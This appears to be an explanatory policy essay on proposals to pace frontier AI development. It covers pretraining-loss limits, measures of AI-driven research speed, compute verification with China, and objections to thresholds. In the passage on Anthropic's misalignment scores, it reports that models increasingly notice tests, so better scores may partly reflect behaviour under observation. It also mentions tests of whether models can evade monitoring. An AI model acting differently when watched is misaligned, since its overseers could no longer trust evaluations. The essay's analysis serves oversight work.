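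OpenAI published the loss figures for its models, which are normally a trade secret. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began solving long-standing open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. That is an argument for setting a limit just above 0.70, because no one can write a test for an unforeseen danger.

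Pachocki wants labs to agree on limits on AI development. They would not cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* quotes him as wanting "an industry standard that specifies a first limit on development".

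On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer replied by publishing his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The most serious is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and now supplies much of a model's ability. Figures for OpenAI's models, which IT之家 takes from Kaplan's article, illustrate this. The capability scores are from Anthropic's version of a benchmark index.

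| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had almost identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 140. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining at OpenAI barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A loss limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would therefore have missed most of the progress made in that period.

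A limit on loss alone could even make models less safe. Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that labs would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, and could use the time to find better training methods. Kaplan adds some evidence that larger pretrained models behave better. On an automated measure of misalignment, where lower is better, Anthropic's recent models improved from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the larger Fable 5.2. But models are also getting better at noticing tests, so the lower scores may partly reflect better behavior under observation.

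Developers can also manipulate loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a developer could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly. If one token in 1,000 contained a Z, and the model's loss on each of those tokens were 100, its average loss would rise by about 0.1. A model with a loss of 0.76 would appear to have a loss of 0.86, with its useful abilities almost intact. An inspector who knew about this trick could catch it, but might not anticipate others.

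A regulator couldn't directly compare different labs' average loss per token, because labs divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a document into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and another splits it into 800 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. The total loss is 800 in both cases, so the models predict the document equally well, although the second appears much weaker. Measuring loss per character would fix this. The regulator would also need a secret collection of text that no lab had trained on.

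Larsen and colleagues conclude that a perplexity limit would be good, but less good than other ways of pacing, and could be one part of a larger system. Kaplan proposes such a system, which, according to IT之家, combines benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI is speeding up research, embedded outside auditors, and a wait before a new model helps build its successor. This combination is harder to game than a single number, but also harder to enforce, because a company that fails one measure can cite its results on the others. A law would therefore have to specify which failures are enough to stop a company.

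Research speed is the most important measure and the least developed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs. By the company's count, Claude has led 26% of this work since August and taken part in more than 90% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). A 50% threshold would already be well exceeded if it counted all the work Claude takes part in, but not yet reached if it counted only the work Claude leads. A law could also track the share of research computing power used for safety, which was 6% in one week of July.

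Outsiders can't yet check such figures properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to verify, but argued that revealing what drives the speedup would give other developers a roadmap. That is a good reason to withhold the evidence from the public, but not from a regulator with a duty of confidentiality. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a regulator with full access would still have to make a judgment.

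### A wait compared with a limit

Anthropic's wait and OpenAI's limit would fail in different ways. The wait ends on a fixed date, even if no one has learned to control the new model. OpenAI's limit is closer to the if-then commitments of 2023 because it ends only when the safety work has succeeded, but it could last for years if the milestone proved difficult. The pressure to redefine the milestone would then grow every month, as it did with Anthropic's old safety levels.

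The proposals also differ in who enforces them. Amodei wants a statute, whereas Pachocki's limits would begin as commitments by the labs and so face the same problems as any other voluntary pause. The two are compatible, because Amodei's proposed agency, which would set thresholds and block models, could enforce a limit of OpenAI's type. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that on the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans. A regulator would find that gap even harder to measure than research speed.

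### What an agreement with China could cover

An American law would leave Chinese labs free to continue. The two governments have already agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomed. They could also require basic safeguards against biological weapons, since both countries would suffer from a pandemic. And they could notify each other when a model crossed an agreed threshold. A shared waiting period or a joint pause would be much harder, because a country that cheated could gain a military advantage.

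China's public position is mixed. According to Hot Air, its official AI safety framework warns of a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement. But when Amodei called for a slowdown in a September essay, a foreign ministry spokesman complained of fearmongering, and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The criticism is understandable, because Amodei proposes both cooperation on safety and tighter controls on chip sales to China. Those controls might push China to negotiate, or they might convince it that the talk of safety is a way to hold it back.

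Scientific American reports that Anthropic has pointed to the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for a global mechanism to slow or pause AI. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union worked for decades. The two sides destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under inspection, and each stationed monitors outside one of the other's missile factories. AI models would be harder to control this way because, unlike missiles, they can be copied in minutes. The treaty also collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of cheating.

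### What inspectors could verify

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to count. They come from very few factories, and large data centers are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. An H100-class chip, the standard in 2023 and 2024, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 chips working for 90 days and need about 45 megawatts of power. Satellites and electricity records could probably reveal a site of that size.

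A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only a tenth as much, or 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial data center could handle. Because most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations, an agreement that covered only very large runs might miss some of the best models. The problem also gets worse as algorithms improve. If they keep improving threefold a year, then three years from now about 1,200 chips could do the work of those 32,000.

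Inspectors could check declared data centers more closely by asking a lab to save copies of its model during training, then rerunning randomly chosen stretches to confirm that training from one copy produces the next. If a lab had falsified ten of 100 stretches, an inspector who reran 20 of them would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one. The lab would have to let the inspector use its code and data, which neither Chinese nor American companies would like. Both might accept a sealed computer that reported only whether the results matched.

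This would do nothing about undeclared sites, so the agreement would also need a reliable count of chips. Congress is considering a Chip Security Act that would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location. That wouldn't reveal what the chips were computing, or cover chips that China makes itself or has already smuggled in. But verification doesn't have to be perfect. In Gan's model of an agreement between two countries, about a one-in-three chance of discovering a breach in time was enough to make cheating unattractive. The chance of discovery would probably be higher than that for a secret program that needed tens of thousands of chips, but it might not be for one that needed 1,200.

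### Models that anyone can download

Downloadable weights limit how long any national threshold can work. When an American developer adds filters to a model that could help with a weapon, the filters protect the public only until someone releases an equally capable model without them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are about six to seven months behind, and Hot Air notes that they released new flagship weights nearly every month of 2026. On those figures, a misuse threshold gives defenders roughly half a year to fix software flaws or prepare vaccines. That time is useful, but a developer acting alone can't keep a capability out of circulation.

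A threshold for a downloadable model also has to apply before the model is released, because no government can recall the copies afterwards or make users wait 90 days before improving them. The model could be more dangerous than tests before release suggest. The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 shows how far reinforcement learning can raise a model's abilities while its pretraining loss stays the same. Somebody with enough computing power could do something similar to downloaded weights, so a regulator would need to leave a margin for such improvements.

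The United States could forbid its companies from using or hosting foreign models that failed its tests. This would protect American developers from competitors with lower safety costs, but a criminal could still run the same models on a private machine. Only an agreement with China on which model weights to withhold would address that risk. China might see some advantage in such an agreement, since anyone who downloaded its models could target Chinese hospitals and power stations.

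### Objections to enforceable thresholds

Hot Air mainly objects that Amodei's plan would hand control of the industry to Anthropic's friends, because the organizations able to audit AI companies share funders, staff and personal ties with Anthropic. It also objects that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in Anthropic's sample legislation would cover smaller companies, and it puts that threshold at 1% of what a real frontier model uses. The 1% figure conflicts with McCandlish's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took under 10²⁶ operations. McCandlish expects the 10²⁵ threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers.

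But the worry about small companies has some basis. At $2 an hour per chip, a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost only about $14 million, which many startups can afford. A revenue test like California's would exempt such startups, and Anthropic's recommendation applies to large developers. The worry about auditors is harder to dismiss, because few people outside this circle have the skills. Government testers would help if the government paid them well enough and barred them for a long time from joining the companies they test.

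The second objection, that a slowdown would hand the lead to China, assumes that Chinese labs would keep their present speed, which ChinaTalk disputes. It estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from the outputs of American models, reuse American labs' proven techniques or steal their secrets. If American labs delayed the release of each new model by an extra six months while continuing to build, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the real gap might widen.

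Limits on computing power would use up more of the lead. In Anthropic's example, effective scale normally doubles every 3.8 months, so a lab that gave up half its computing power would fall back by about 3.8 months if its algorithms kept improving as before. That is more than half of a six- or seven-month lead. Several such cuts, or a pause of a year or more, would endanger the lead further, and ChinaTalk's estimates would be too optimistic if Chinese labs turned out to depend less on American ones. Hot Air offers some evidence for this, citing an index on which a Chinese model released in November was only 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra, though a single index may not measure the abilities that matter most.

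Other critics fear that fixed rules will soon be out of date. The compute thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act already are, and a loss limit that stopped GPT-4.5 instead of o3 would have been too. Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, and that by the time a technology's effects can be foreseen, they may be hard to manage. An agency that can revise its thresholds would avoid some of these problems, but the more discretion it has, the more easily a president can use it against a company he dislikes. Amodei would limit the agency's power to a few specified dangers and add protections against political favoritism. Requiring the agency to publish each threshold before enforcing it would also help, and would have made the June withdrawal easier for Anthropic to predict.

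Some people think superintelligent AI is unsafe to build at any speed. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw it, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei replies that a pause is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because he believes it can be made safe. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe the technology could not be made safe. Mowshowitz says Amodei does not explain how the company would find that out, and wants him to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined.

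Enforcing a ban would require much of the same work as enforcing a threshold. Officials would have to define the forbidden capability, test for it before a model reached it, and detect secret training abroad. So people who want a halt have reason to support testing laws and inspections even if they think the first thresholds are too lax. Their criticism of the speed limit is stronger. In the invented case above, a 90-day wait delays the sixth model by four months and then permits it. If four months of safety research isn't enough to make that model controllable, the developer can obey the law without reducing the danger.
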